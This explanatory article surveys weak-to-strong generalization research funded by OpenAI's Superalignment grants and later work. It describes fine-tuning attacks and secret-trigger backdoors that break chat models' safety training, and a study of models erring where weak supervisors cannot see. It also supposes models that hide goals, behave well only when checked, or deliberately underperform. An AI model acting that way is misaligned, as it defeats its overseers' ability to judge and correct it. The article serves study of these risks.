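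Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, almost certainly received a Superalignment grant. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Ho received $133,000 from OpenAI but doesn't name the program. The tax return lists a Superalignment Research Grant of exactly that amount to the university.

None of the seven is listed as a Superalignment Fellow, but three were doctoral students: Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda at Princeton, and Kenneth Li at Harvard. They credited Superalignment Fast Grants, a name that also covered the fellowships. If most of the 50 winners were students, as the remaining budget suggests, most of the unidentified winners probably were too. Students were also the winners whose careers a grant was most likely to change.

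### Why a bigger student can outperform its teacher

In April 2024 Sanjeev Arora of Princeton and Zhiyuan Li of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago won a joint award to study weak-to-strong generalization. Li told the institute that they were researching its theoretical foundation and hoped to design new algorithms for better alignment.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student could outperform its teacher simply by being bigger, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, a theoretical paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. OpenAI's GPT-4 students may have outperformed their teachers because they had already learned the subjects during their enormous pretraining. An "OpenAI superalignment grant" supported two of the paper's six authors, Arora and Li, according to the acknowledgments.

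To get results they could prove, the researchers used a very simple network:

f(x) = w₁·σ(u₁·x) + w₂·σ(u₂·x) + … + w_m·σ(u_m·x)

The input *x* is a list of numbers. Each of the *m* units multiplies these by its own list of random numbers, *u*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, σ, to the total. The network outputs a weighted sum of the units' results. Training changes only the weights *w* in this sum, which form the top layer, while the *u*'s, which form the lower layer, keep their random values. In one version of the model, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the other, σ returns its input unchanged, which makes the whole network linear, and some of the numbers in *x* vary much more than others.

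The teacher has few units and trains on true answers until it reaches the lowest error those units allow. The student has many units, starts with every top-layer weight at zero, and trains only on the teacher's answers. Medvedev and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference from the true answer, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

A student this large can reproduce its teacher perfectly, and with enough training it will. Its advantage comes from the order in which it learns. Mathematically, the teacher's answers are a sum of independent patterns, and the student's units respond strongly to some patterns and weakly to others. After training for a time *t*, the student has copied this share of a pattern whose strength is λ:

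1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose λ is 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another. At time 5, the student has copied 99% of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. By time 1,000, it has copied almost all of both, including the teacher's mistakes.

Stopping at time 5 therefore helps if the truth lies in strong patterns and the teacher's mistakes lie in weak ones. Medvedev and colleagues assumed the first and proved that most of the teacher's error lies in weak patterns, provided the teacher has enough units. Each of the teacher's units mixes strong and weak patterns, and the teacher has too few units to match the true answers without also adding some weak patterns. A student that stops in time keeps the strong patterns and leaves out most of the weak ones the teacher added.

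This may explain why, in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Medvedev and colleagues also faced the same practical obstacle. In their ReLU simulations, they could find the best stopping time for each teacher only by comparing the student with the true answers. Their theorems specify when to stop, but the formula requires knowing which patterns contain the truth.

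### How much better the student can get

If the teacher's error is *L*, the student's error can be as low as L² in the linear network and L^1.49 in the ReLU network, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The ReLU exponent relies on an assumption called Gaussian universality, which researchers have confirmed in many experiments but not proved for this case. Even without that assumption, the ratio of the ReLU student's error to the teacher's approaches zero as the teacher grows.

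The simulations did at least as well as the theorems. With a ReLU student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256, the best-fitting curve was 1.18·L^1.85. For linear networks, it was 1.12·L^2.03. If a linear teacher's error is 0.08, that curve gives

student's error = 1.12 × 0.08^2.03 ≈ 0.0066

PGR ≥ (0.08 − 0.0066) / 0.08 ≈ 0.92

The student closes at least 92% of the gap. The true percentage could be higher because the calculation assumes that a student trained on true answers would make no errors, which makes the gap as large as possible.

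If a teacher's error were 0.02, its student's error would be about 0.0004, and PGR would be at least 0.98. PGR approaches 1 whenever the student's error shrinks faster than the teacher's, no matter how much faster. Medvedev and colleagues therefore considered PGR too coarse a measure and compared the errors directly.

In these examples, the errors shrink toward zero as the networks grow. Another theorem covers problems that get harder as the networks grow, so the teacher's error stays roughly constant. It guarantees a student error of at most 100·L², where L is the teacher's error. This bound is lower than the teacher's error only if L is below 0.01.

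### Why a poor teacher still produces a poor student

The same paper proves a limit on how far any such student can get:

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾·L²

The student's error can't be lower than order L², so the linear result is the best possible up to constants and logarithmic factors. For the teacher with an error of 0.08, the limit is 0.0060, just below the 0.0066 on the fitted curve. The limit is much more restrictive when the teacher is bad.

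| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student's error | Largest share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.006 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 0.034 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |

The teacher in the last row has learned almost nothing. A network trained to minimize squared error keeps its answers close to zero when it has little to go on, because large wrong answers add more error than small ones. If the true answers have a typical size of 1, this teacher's answers have a typical size of at most √(1 − 0.99), or 0.1. The student starts at zero and moves toward the teacher's answers, so its answers never become larger than the teacher's. They therefore miss the true answers by at least 0.9 on a typical question, so the squared error is at least 0.81. A more careful argument raises the minimum to the 0.90 in the table.

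The simpler argument also applies to bootstrapping, in which each student teaches the next. No student in the chain can have larger answers than the one before it, so the last student's error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², where L is the starting error. If L is 0.08, this minimum is about 0.0017, which leaves some room for improvement over a single step. But if the first teacher is nearly useless, the last student will be too, however long the chain is.

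This limit doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's language experiments. The theorem covers a student whose trainable weights start at zero, even if its fixed features came from pretraining, whereas GPT-4 started with everything it had already learned. A student like GPT-4 may know more than its teacher before the teacher starts training it. The paper's example is a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who doesn't speak Chinese. OpenAI's image experiment was much closer to the theorem's setting because it trained a new classifier on top of a fixed model.

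The limit also applies to squared error, whereas Burns and colleagues scored their language tasks by the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly. A student whose answers were always one hundredth of the true value would have a squared error of about 0.98, almost as bad as always answering zero. But its answers would all have the correct sign, so if positive numbers meant yes and negative numbers meant no, it would get every question right. A barely competent teacher might therefore be less of an obstacle on yes-or-no tasks than the table suggests.

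Arora and Li's project produced the theory Li had described to TTIC. It shows that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, but only when the student's features suit the problem. The paper mainly analyzes standard training, so the new algorithms would have to come from other work.

### Safety training beyond the first few words

Qi and Panda's award paid for research on a more immediate problem, which is that people often find ways to make chat models comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced many of these failures to safety training that mainly changes how a model begins its answer, for example by making an apology likely. If an attacker gets the model past the opening, the rest of its behavior may be little different from what it was before safety training.

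The researchers proposed two remedies. One was to add training data that extends the safety training further into the answer. The other protects a model's opening words when a customer fine-tunes it on new examples. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps making the words in those examples more likely. The new method weakens that push once a word has become much more likely than it was in the original safe model, by multiplying each training step by

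weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β)

Here *p_new* is the probability that the model now gives to the next token in the example, *p_original* is the probability the safe model gave it, and β controls how strictly the method holds the model to its original behavior. The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two probabilities are equal. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely as it was, its weight falls to about 0.02 if it is among the second through fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 if it comes later. The model can therefore still learn a new task, but its first few words hardly change.

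They tested the method on two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The table shows how often the Llama model complied with harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning examples | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
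| Harmful answers only after a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmless summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The last row matters because nobody in that test was trying to break the model. The new method also reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Llama scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on the summaries. The largest loss was on grade-school math, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma had no such loss.

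The protection works only when the company controls the fine-tuning, as OpenAI does when customers fine-tune its models through its service. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it the ordinary way. Qi and colleagues also expected that attackers might find ways to adapt.

The paper is about a failure that people can easily recognize, so it does not address the problem of judges who can't evaluate an answer. It was still eligible for a grant because OpenAI's list of topics included resistance to hostile inputs.

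Both students were already in the field. In 2023 they had worked together on images that make chat models ignore their safety training, and Qi had led a study of how fine-tuning breaks that training. The attacks in the table's first three rows come from that study. The new paper came out in June 2024, about three months after OpenAI's deadline for answering applicants. Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided the computing power. The award probably helped the students continue research they had already chosen.

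### A display of what a chatbot assumes about its user

Kenneth Li's award helped fund *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), a Harvard interpretability project for ordinary users. The dashboard shows people a chatbot's internal estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as they talk to it.

The researchers built it with linear probes, simple classifiers that Burns and colleagues had also used. They had language models write 1,000 to 1,500 artificial conversations for each category, such as older adults, and trained the probes to recognize the categories from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. Accuracy mostly leveled off by 300 to 500 conversations per category. A second set of probes let users change the model's estimates and see how its answers changed.

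In a user study, participants noticed subtle biases that the researchers had not expected, especially in how the model treated people of different socioeconomic status. The group was small and highly educated, so the study is better evidence that a dashboard can reveal such biases than of how the public would use one. The probes also depend on what the model has learned. The researchers left out nonbinary users because the model's internal representation of them seemed inaccurate and offensive, and sometimes conflated gender identity with sexuality.

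The dashboard is still far from the lie detector OpenAI hoped for, because a user's age is much easier to define and check than a model's honesty. The researchers suggested that later versions could display features relevant to safety.

This work, too, seems to have been under way before the money arrived. The paper's reference list shows that the researchers looked up the documentation for two pieces of web software on March 15 and 16, 2024, and OpenAI had promised its grant decisions by March 17. Li also had a fellowship from Harvard's Kempner Institute, and the project received money from Open Philanthropy and two other charitable funders. He had also worked on the subject before, including on a 2023 method for getting more truthful answers from a language model by changing its internal activity.

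### Two professors with less to show so far

Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, received $200,000. The university announced the award in *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* on September 18, 2024, six months after OpenAI's deadline for replying to applicants. In 2025 Forbes put Meng on its 30 Under 30 Asia list for research on AI reasoning and responsible development. Meng told UVA Engineering that the research addressed "the pressing challenges of AI alignment" and aimed to develop methods for training safe and beneficial superintelligent systems.

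The university was still promoting the funded project in that profile but did not connect it to any particular paper, so the profile is weak evidence of what the $200,000 produced. It does strongly suggest that Meng wanted the work to count as alignment research. The same training method can improve both a model's reasoning and its alignment, so it is hard to tell from a general description how much of the work is about safety.

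Ho's project at Washington University is closer to the problem that worried OpenAI, because its weak teachers are people rather than small language models. Ho planned to study how and when their supervision could improve a strong model. WashU compared this to chess, where a beginner may learn more from a slightly better player than from a world champion, whose games reach positions a beginner rarely sees. The analogy fits only loosely, because in superalignment the teacher knows less than the student.

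### Who was still working on alignment

OpenAI wanted the grants to bring new people into the field. The table compares what each known recipient did before the grant with the latest record of their work. "Unknown" means the latest record dates from 2024, so the person may well have continued.

| Recipient | Before the grant | Latest record | Status in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Li | Deep learning theory | Random feature paper, 2025 | Published on the funded problem |
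| Sanjeev Arora | Theoretical computer science and deep learning theory | Random feature paper, 2025 | Published on the funded problem |
| Yu Meng | Unclear | University profile, 2025 | Described own work as alignment |
| Xiangyu Qi | AI safety | Paper on safety training, 2024 | Unknown |
| Ashwinee Panda | AI safety | Paper on safety training, 2024 | Unknown |
| Kenneth Li | Truthfulness and interpretability | Dashboard paper, 2024 | Unknown |
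| Chien-Ju Ho | Unclear | Award for work on weak supervision, 2024 | Unknown |

Three of the seven were active in alignment in 2025 or later, and none is known to have gone back to other work. The three account for two of the 50 awards, so the share of awards with a recipient still active could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

Zhiyuan Li is the clearest example of the kind of newcomer OpenAI was looking for. TTIC describes his main interests as the theory of deep learning, including how training algorithms favor some solutions over others, and the random feature paper applies that expertise to a question from the Superalignment team. He and Arora, whose path was similar, could take up the question without giving up their previous research, which makes it easy for a professor to enter or leave the field. One paper in 2025 shows that they did the work OpenAI paid for, but a two-year grant would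 have run until about April 2026, so the paper can't show whether they continued without the money.

Qi, Panda and Kenneth Li had all published on safety or truthfulness in 2023, before they could have won a grant. Even if all three are still in the field, the money may have had little to do with it. Students new to the subject would be better evidence of the program's effect, but there are none among the known recipients.

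## How others explained and tested weak-to-strong generalization, 2024–2026

Researchers with no known tie to OpenAI's grants began studying weak-to-strong generalization almost immediately. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, two university groups posted theories of why it happens. At least five more theory papers appeared at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2025, and more came out in October and November 2026.

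*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026), which is about how to choose a weak supervisor, together cite at least 22 follow-up papers to the 2023 work with "weak-to-strong" in the title. Their subjects include image recognition, reasoning, debate between AI systems and misleading patterns in training data.

### Correct neighbors and wrong labels

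The main theories differ on why a student often doesn't copy all of its teacher's mistakes, even when it could. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) looks at which examples lie close to the mistakes. It considers a crude teacher that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any review containing "horrible" as negative.

This teacher would get "an incredible waste of money" wrong and "a horrible waste of money" right. A student that has learned English treats the two phrases as nearly the same, so it can't easily give them opposite labels. If most reviews similar to a mislabeled one have correct labels, the student fits the labels best overall by giving the mislabeled review the correct label too.

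Lang and colleagues call the property that makes this work expansion. Take any sufficiently large set U of wrongly labeled examples, and let N(U) be all the examples close to a member of U. The data expand by a factor *c* if

share of all correctly labeled examples that are in N(U) > *c* × share of all wrongly labeled examples that are in U

When *c* is large, a student that usually treats neighbors alike can't repeat many of the teacher's mistakes without contradicting many of the teacher's correct labels. The same reasoning applies to examples the teacher left unlabeled, such as reviews with neither word.

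The student's representation also has to capture the right similarities between reviews. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the two rules exactly. A simple classifier built on a pretrained sentence model did better than the rules and also worked reasonably well on reviews the rules didn't cover.

Earlier theory could not explain this. Much of it treated wrong labels as random noise, but a weak model makes the same mistake each time it sees the same example. Lang and colleagues applied one existing guarantee to their review example and found that it ensured only that a student would be wrong on at most 36% of the labeled reviews if its teacher was wrong on 10%.

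The theory also suggests where human supervision might fail. If reviewers misjudge every proof that relies on a certain trick, those proofs may have no correctly labeled neighbors to help the student override the mistake. Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher is right more than half the time on each class of examples, which is a mild assumption for film reviews but might not hold for work that people can't understand.

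### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

The other theory from May 2024 gives a number for the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared difference from the true answers, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

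Suppose the true answer to each of two questions is 2, and the teacher answers 1 and 5. The two questions look identical in the student's features, so the student has to give both the same answer. The answer that best fits 1 and 5 is 3.

- Teacher's error: (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5
- Misfit: (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4
- Student's error: (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1, which is 5 − 4

The proof uses the geometry of right triangles. The student chooses the point closest to the teacher's answers from the set of answers it can give. If that set includes the truth and is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, then the lines from the student's point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth. A student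 that trains only its top layer, with squared error as its loss, has a convex set of possible answers.

The condition that the set includes the truth is harder to meet. If the true answers in the example had been 1 and 5, the teacher would have been perfect, and the student would still have answered 3 and 3. The misfit would still have been 4, but all of it would have been the student's error. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in simulations, so that the one with better features was the teacher, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. They also found that the larger network isn't always the stronger one. When they cut the pretraining data sharply, the smaller network learned better features.

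They tested the formula on three sets of molecules, using models that predicted properties such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. The student was a 12-layer network pretrained for 100 passes through its data, and the teachers were 2-layer networks pretrained for two passes. Across the teachers, the gain closely followed the misfit. On one dataset, the researchers subtracted the misfit from each of eight teachers' errors and chose the student with the lowest result. That student was the best of the eight, but its error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90. The other seven students also exceeded their limits. A more general version of the theorem allows for this by adding error terms for imperfect features and limited data.

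Charikar's group worked with money from the Simons Foundation's investigator awards. Pabbaraju then helped extend the result to yes-or-no questions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a version for cross-entropy, the loss that Burns and colleagues had used for their language tasks. The misfit is now the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

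D(s‖w) = s·ln(s/w) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − w))

Here *s* is the student's probability of yes and *w* is the teacher's. This measure isn't symmetric. The guarantee requires the student to minimize D(s‖w), but ordinary fine-tuning minimizes D(w‖s).

For example, suppose the true probability of yes is 0.8 on two questions that look identical to the student, and the teacher assigns them 0.5 and 0.9. Minimizing D(s‖w) gives a student that assigns 0.75 to both, and its cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by 0.112, which exactly equals the misfit. Ordinary fine-tuning gives 0.70. That student still does better than its teacher, but only by 0.093, which is less than its misfit on either measure, so the guarantee fails. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also needed a convex set of students, so they trained weighted averages of many classifiers, and 100 were often enough for the theory to fit well. Their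 theorem therefore applies more to a modified training method than to the one in OpenAI's paper.

### Success or random guessing

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) asked how bad a teacher can be. They studied yes-or-no questions in an idealized model with many more features than examples. The teacher learns from a small set of correctly labeled examples, then labels a much larger set for the student. The student can represent everything the teacher has learned, including its mistakes.

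Each model's features emphasize some directions in the data over others, and the student's features emphasize the true one more strongly. Wu and Sahai split what the student learns into true signal and contamination. If λ is the ratio of signal to contamination, then

student's accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

The student's accuracy is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 10. As the problem grows, either λ grows without limit and the student becomes nearly perfect, or λ shrinks to zero and the student ends up guessing. Which of these happens depends on how many labels the teacher provides and how the two models' features are arranged.

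They simulated both outcomes, giving the teacher 50 true labels each time, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. In one simulation, the student had 2,500 features with 10 emphasized directions, and it became more accurate as it received more of the teacher's labels. In the other, the student had 353 features with 22 emphasized directions, and it failed, as the theory predicted.

A nearly useless teacher can therefore produce an excellent student. This doesn't contradict the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because their limit applies to squared error, not yes-or-no accuracy. Wu and Sahai's result also depends on the student having better features than the teacher. In their model, a student can't improve by teaching a copy of itself.

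This paper's acknowledgments list a Superalignment grant, so it was not independent of OpenAI. The grant was presumably part of the money OpenAI's nonprofit paid to the University of California, Berkeley, where both researchers worked. They are two more known beneficiaries of the program, and their 2025 paper addressed its central problem.

The grants also contributed indirectly to Oliveira and Paquette's *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), which built on Medvedev and colleagues' grant-supported paper. Oliveira and Paquette thanked Nati Srebro, who co-wrote the earlier paper, for suggesting the topic, and listed Google and Canadian and US government agencies among their funders. They found that if a task has a simple part and a complex part, the best time to stop training can differ between the two, in which case no single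 stopping time gives the student the full possible improvement.

### Students that learn new features

Most of these theories assume that the student's internal features stay fixed and only the top layer is trained. Burns and colleagues had found larger gains when they trained the whole model, so from 2025 theorists tried to explain how a weak teacher's labels could change those features.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses a simple model of image recognition. A picture of a dog may contain an easy sign, such as a face, a hard one, such as a tail in a corner, or both. The teacher can use only the easy signs and guesses at random when a picture has only hard ones. But it correctly labels pictures that contain both, and the student can learn to recognize a tail from these. The student can then classify pictures on which its teacher could only guess. The theory requires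 enough pictures with both signs.

With little data, the student memorizes irrelevant details of its training pictures. It can still generalize almost perfectly above a certain number of examples, but below that number the memorization ruins its performance. With plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's labels. In simulations, training it further until it matched every label raised its error to about the teacher's level. This is another possible explanation for the rise and fall in accuracy that OpenAI's team observed.

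In the other two models, the student brings useful knowledge from its pretraining. In Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from the same December 2025 conference as Oh and colleagues' paper, the student starts with a hard feature that is useful for many tasks but lacks the easy feature specific to the new task. It learns the easy feature from the teacher and keeps the hard one, which the teacher could not have taught it. Their theorem covers only one training step.

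They also identified a more ordinary cause. Training methods often include a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. A student with a suitable penalty can correct for a teacher whose penalty was too small. But if the teacher's penalty was already at its best value or higher, a student of the same kind could not outperform it. Weak-to-strong generalization that only corrects a teacher's poor tuning has little to do with superhuman AI.

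Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed many training steps and studied reward models. The true reward in their model is a sum over tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction in the data that matters for one task. Pretraining gives the student a small region that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. Labels from a teacher specialized in one task then lead the student to the direction for that task.

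If the region has *s* dimensions, the student needs about s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or roughly 1,000 examples for 100 dimensions. The corresponding formula for training the teacher gives about 10 billion examples when there are 10,000 input numbers and the target is fairly hard. The student needs fewer examples because of how much it already knows, which supports Burns and colleagues' view that weak labels mainly draw out existing knowledge.

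Awano and Suzuki also proved that the student does not forget other tasks, provided those tasks have more of its units than the new task does. In their model, standard fine-tuning on the true reward makes the student forget tasks that resemble the new one. The choice of training examples, rather than the weak supervision itself, may account for much of this difference, because the weak-to-strong student trains almost entirely on examples from the relevant region, while the standard one trains on examples from all regions.

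### What a supervisor could check

Anyone relying on one of these theories to supervise a superhuman system would need to know that the theory's conditions hold for a task on which nobody has the true answers.

| Theory | What people could observe | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Correct neighbors (Lang and colleagues) | Whether the student treats similar examples alike | That the teacher's mistakes have enough correctly labeled neighbors |
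| Gain from disagreement (Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | How much the student and teacher disagree | That the student's features can express the right answer |
| Success or guessing (Wu and Sahai) | How many labels the teacher provides | That the student's features emphasize the true signal strongly enough |
| New features (Oh and colleagues; Awano and Suzuki) | How long the student has trained | That the data or the pretraining contain the right features |

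The disagreement result comes closest to a practical tool, because people could measure the misfit without an answer key. OpenAI's paper had no way to verify that a student was better than its teacher, and the misfit would give a minimum for the student's gain. But a student that disagrees because it has misunderstood the task can have the same misfit as one that disagrees because it is right. Whether the misfit reflects a real gain depends on the assumption in the right-hand column, and every theory in the table depends on an assumption of that kind. The theories explain a learning effect well, but at best a supervisor can use them to identify which assumptions to worry about.

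### Similar models make similar mistakes

Some experiments on real language models bear more directly on supervision. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a teacher is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as its student. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions anyway. Their measure is

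similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the questions: 81% that both get right and 1% that both get wrong. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For questions with more than two options, the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

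Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks with the confidence loss. The students gained much less from teachers that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of that reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student. Controlling for those differences weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

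| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling with all of the teacher's knowledge added | 89.2% |

These averages imply a PGR of about 46%, close to the half that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, although these models were much smaller and anyone could download them. The last row gives reason to question OpenAI's definition of the ceiling. Goel and colleagues argue that a weak teacher has some knowledge that the student would not learn even from true labels. On questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since the questions were yes-or-no. On questions that the teacher got wrong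 and the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn most of those answers from its own knowledge.

Goel and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is the most important result for superalignment because, if the trend continues, a chain of AI supervisors like the one OpenAI planned would lose some of its value as the models improved. Each model would be more likely to miss the mistakes that the previous one missed.

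When nine AI models judged other models' written answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A developer therefore can't make a judge impartial just by choosing a different model from the one being graded.

Goel and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown correlation, not causation, and had measured similarity only with multiple-choice questions. They also did not test people as teachers. A student model may share fewer mistakes with people than with another model, which would help, but it may have learned to reproduce human mistakes from training on human writing.

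### Good behavior where the teacher can see

A student can have a high average score and still behave badly in the cases its supervisor can't judge. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, June 2024) looked for this pattern. The team, from Renmin University of China and the technology company Tencent, had Chinese government funding.

They trained weak models to recognize which of two chatbot answers was less harmful, then used them to teach stronger "student" models. In some runs they added a conflicting goal. One version directly rewarded the student for favoring the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. A more realistic version added 4,000 examples that taught the student to prefer helpful answers, which sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm.

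A conflicting goal will naturally cause some mistakes, and the researchers wanted to know where they occurred. They counted a model as knowing the answer to a question if a copy trained on true labels put at least 75% probability on the right answer. They then calculated

deception score = new mistakes on questions the student knows and the teacher doesn't / all new mistakes

If the conflict caused 100 new mistakes and 30 were on such questions, the score would be 0.3. In the reward-modeling experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap between student and teacher grew. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained models directly on preferences, including with the more capable Mistral 7B as the student.

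Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only on correct, confident labels did not lower the scores, but placing a model of intermediate size between teacher and student lowered them somewhat. This modestly supports bootstrapping, which had helped little with reward modeling in OpenAI's experiments.

"Deception" is too strong a word for what Yang and colleagues measured. They wrote that any score above zero indicates deception, but random mistakes would also produce a positive score, because some would fall on questions whose answers only the student knows. They addressed this by showing that scores grew faster than the number of such questions. But a simpler explanation than deception could also account for this growth. The teacher's labels are least reliable on these questions, so they constrain the student less, and a competing goal can influence it more easily. The researchers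 acknowledged a similar ambiguity in their runs without a conflicting goal, where they could not separate deception from the effect of bad labels.

The finding matters even if the student model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. When a student has to satisfy two goals, much of the damage can occur where its supervisor is least able to notice it, and more of it occurs there as the student gets stronger. This is a practical concern because real training always combines several goals.

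### A student with nothing to hide

A more basic objection is that all of these experiments test a student's abilities but not its goals. The students had no known goals of their own before training, and no reason to want their teachers to stay wrong. Their bad answers came from copied mistakes, missing knowledge or goals the researchers had added. Superalignment also concerns a model that knows the right answer, knows which answer its supervisor would approve, and chooses between them based on its own goals.

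PGR can't identify such a model. Suppose one student gives good answers because it has learned what its supervisor wants, and another gives the same answers because it expects someone to check them. Both will get the same score on a test with an answer key unless the second student fails to recognize the test and concludes that nobody can check its answers. A model could also hold back its abilities, and the resulting low PGR would look like a failure of the training method.

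Burns and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they listed among their assumptions that the base model is honest and has no goals of its own. OpenAI planned to look for hidden intentions with other methods, by searching inside models and stress-testing them. Weak-to-strong training was meant to help people convey what they want when they can't judge the results, a problem that remains even when the model is perfectly cooperative.

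This is a fair defense of the research, since a method that failed with a cooperative student would be unlikely to work with a hostile one. But it makes the method depend on other methods that were no more advanced, because developers would first need good evidence that a model isn't misleading them. Getting that evidence reliably would itself solve one of the hardest parts of superalignment. A more direct experiment would train a hidden goal into the student before weak supervision begins, then measure whether the goal survives and whether PGR gives any sign of it.

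## AI agents take up the problem at Anthropic in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic used AI agents, all copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, to look for better methods of weak-to-strong generalization. The Superalignment team had devised both the test problem and its measure, PGR. The experiment was also a small trial of the team's goal of building an automated alignment researcher.

Two former members of the Superalignment team, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and Joe Benton. Kirchner's and Leike's names come last, where senior researchers who guided a project usually appear, and asterisks seem to mark Wen and Qiu as joint lead authors. Part of the research took place in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports safety research by people from outside the company. In its own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*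 (2026), Anthropic simply calls it a Fellows study. Most likely, Leike and Kirchner helped choose and guide the project and newer researchers did much of the work.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, as a reward model does. OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap in this setting.

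Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, including plain training on the teacher's labels and training on only its most confident ones. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

Nine agents then took over, each with a separate workspace, the code for the earlier methods and the tools to train models. They posted findings to a shared forum and shared their code. The researchers had removed the true labels from the workspaces, so an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

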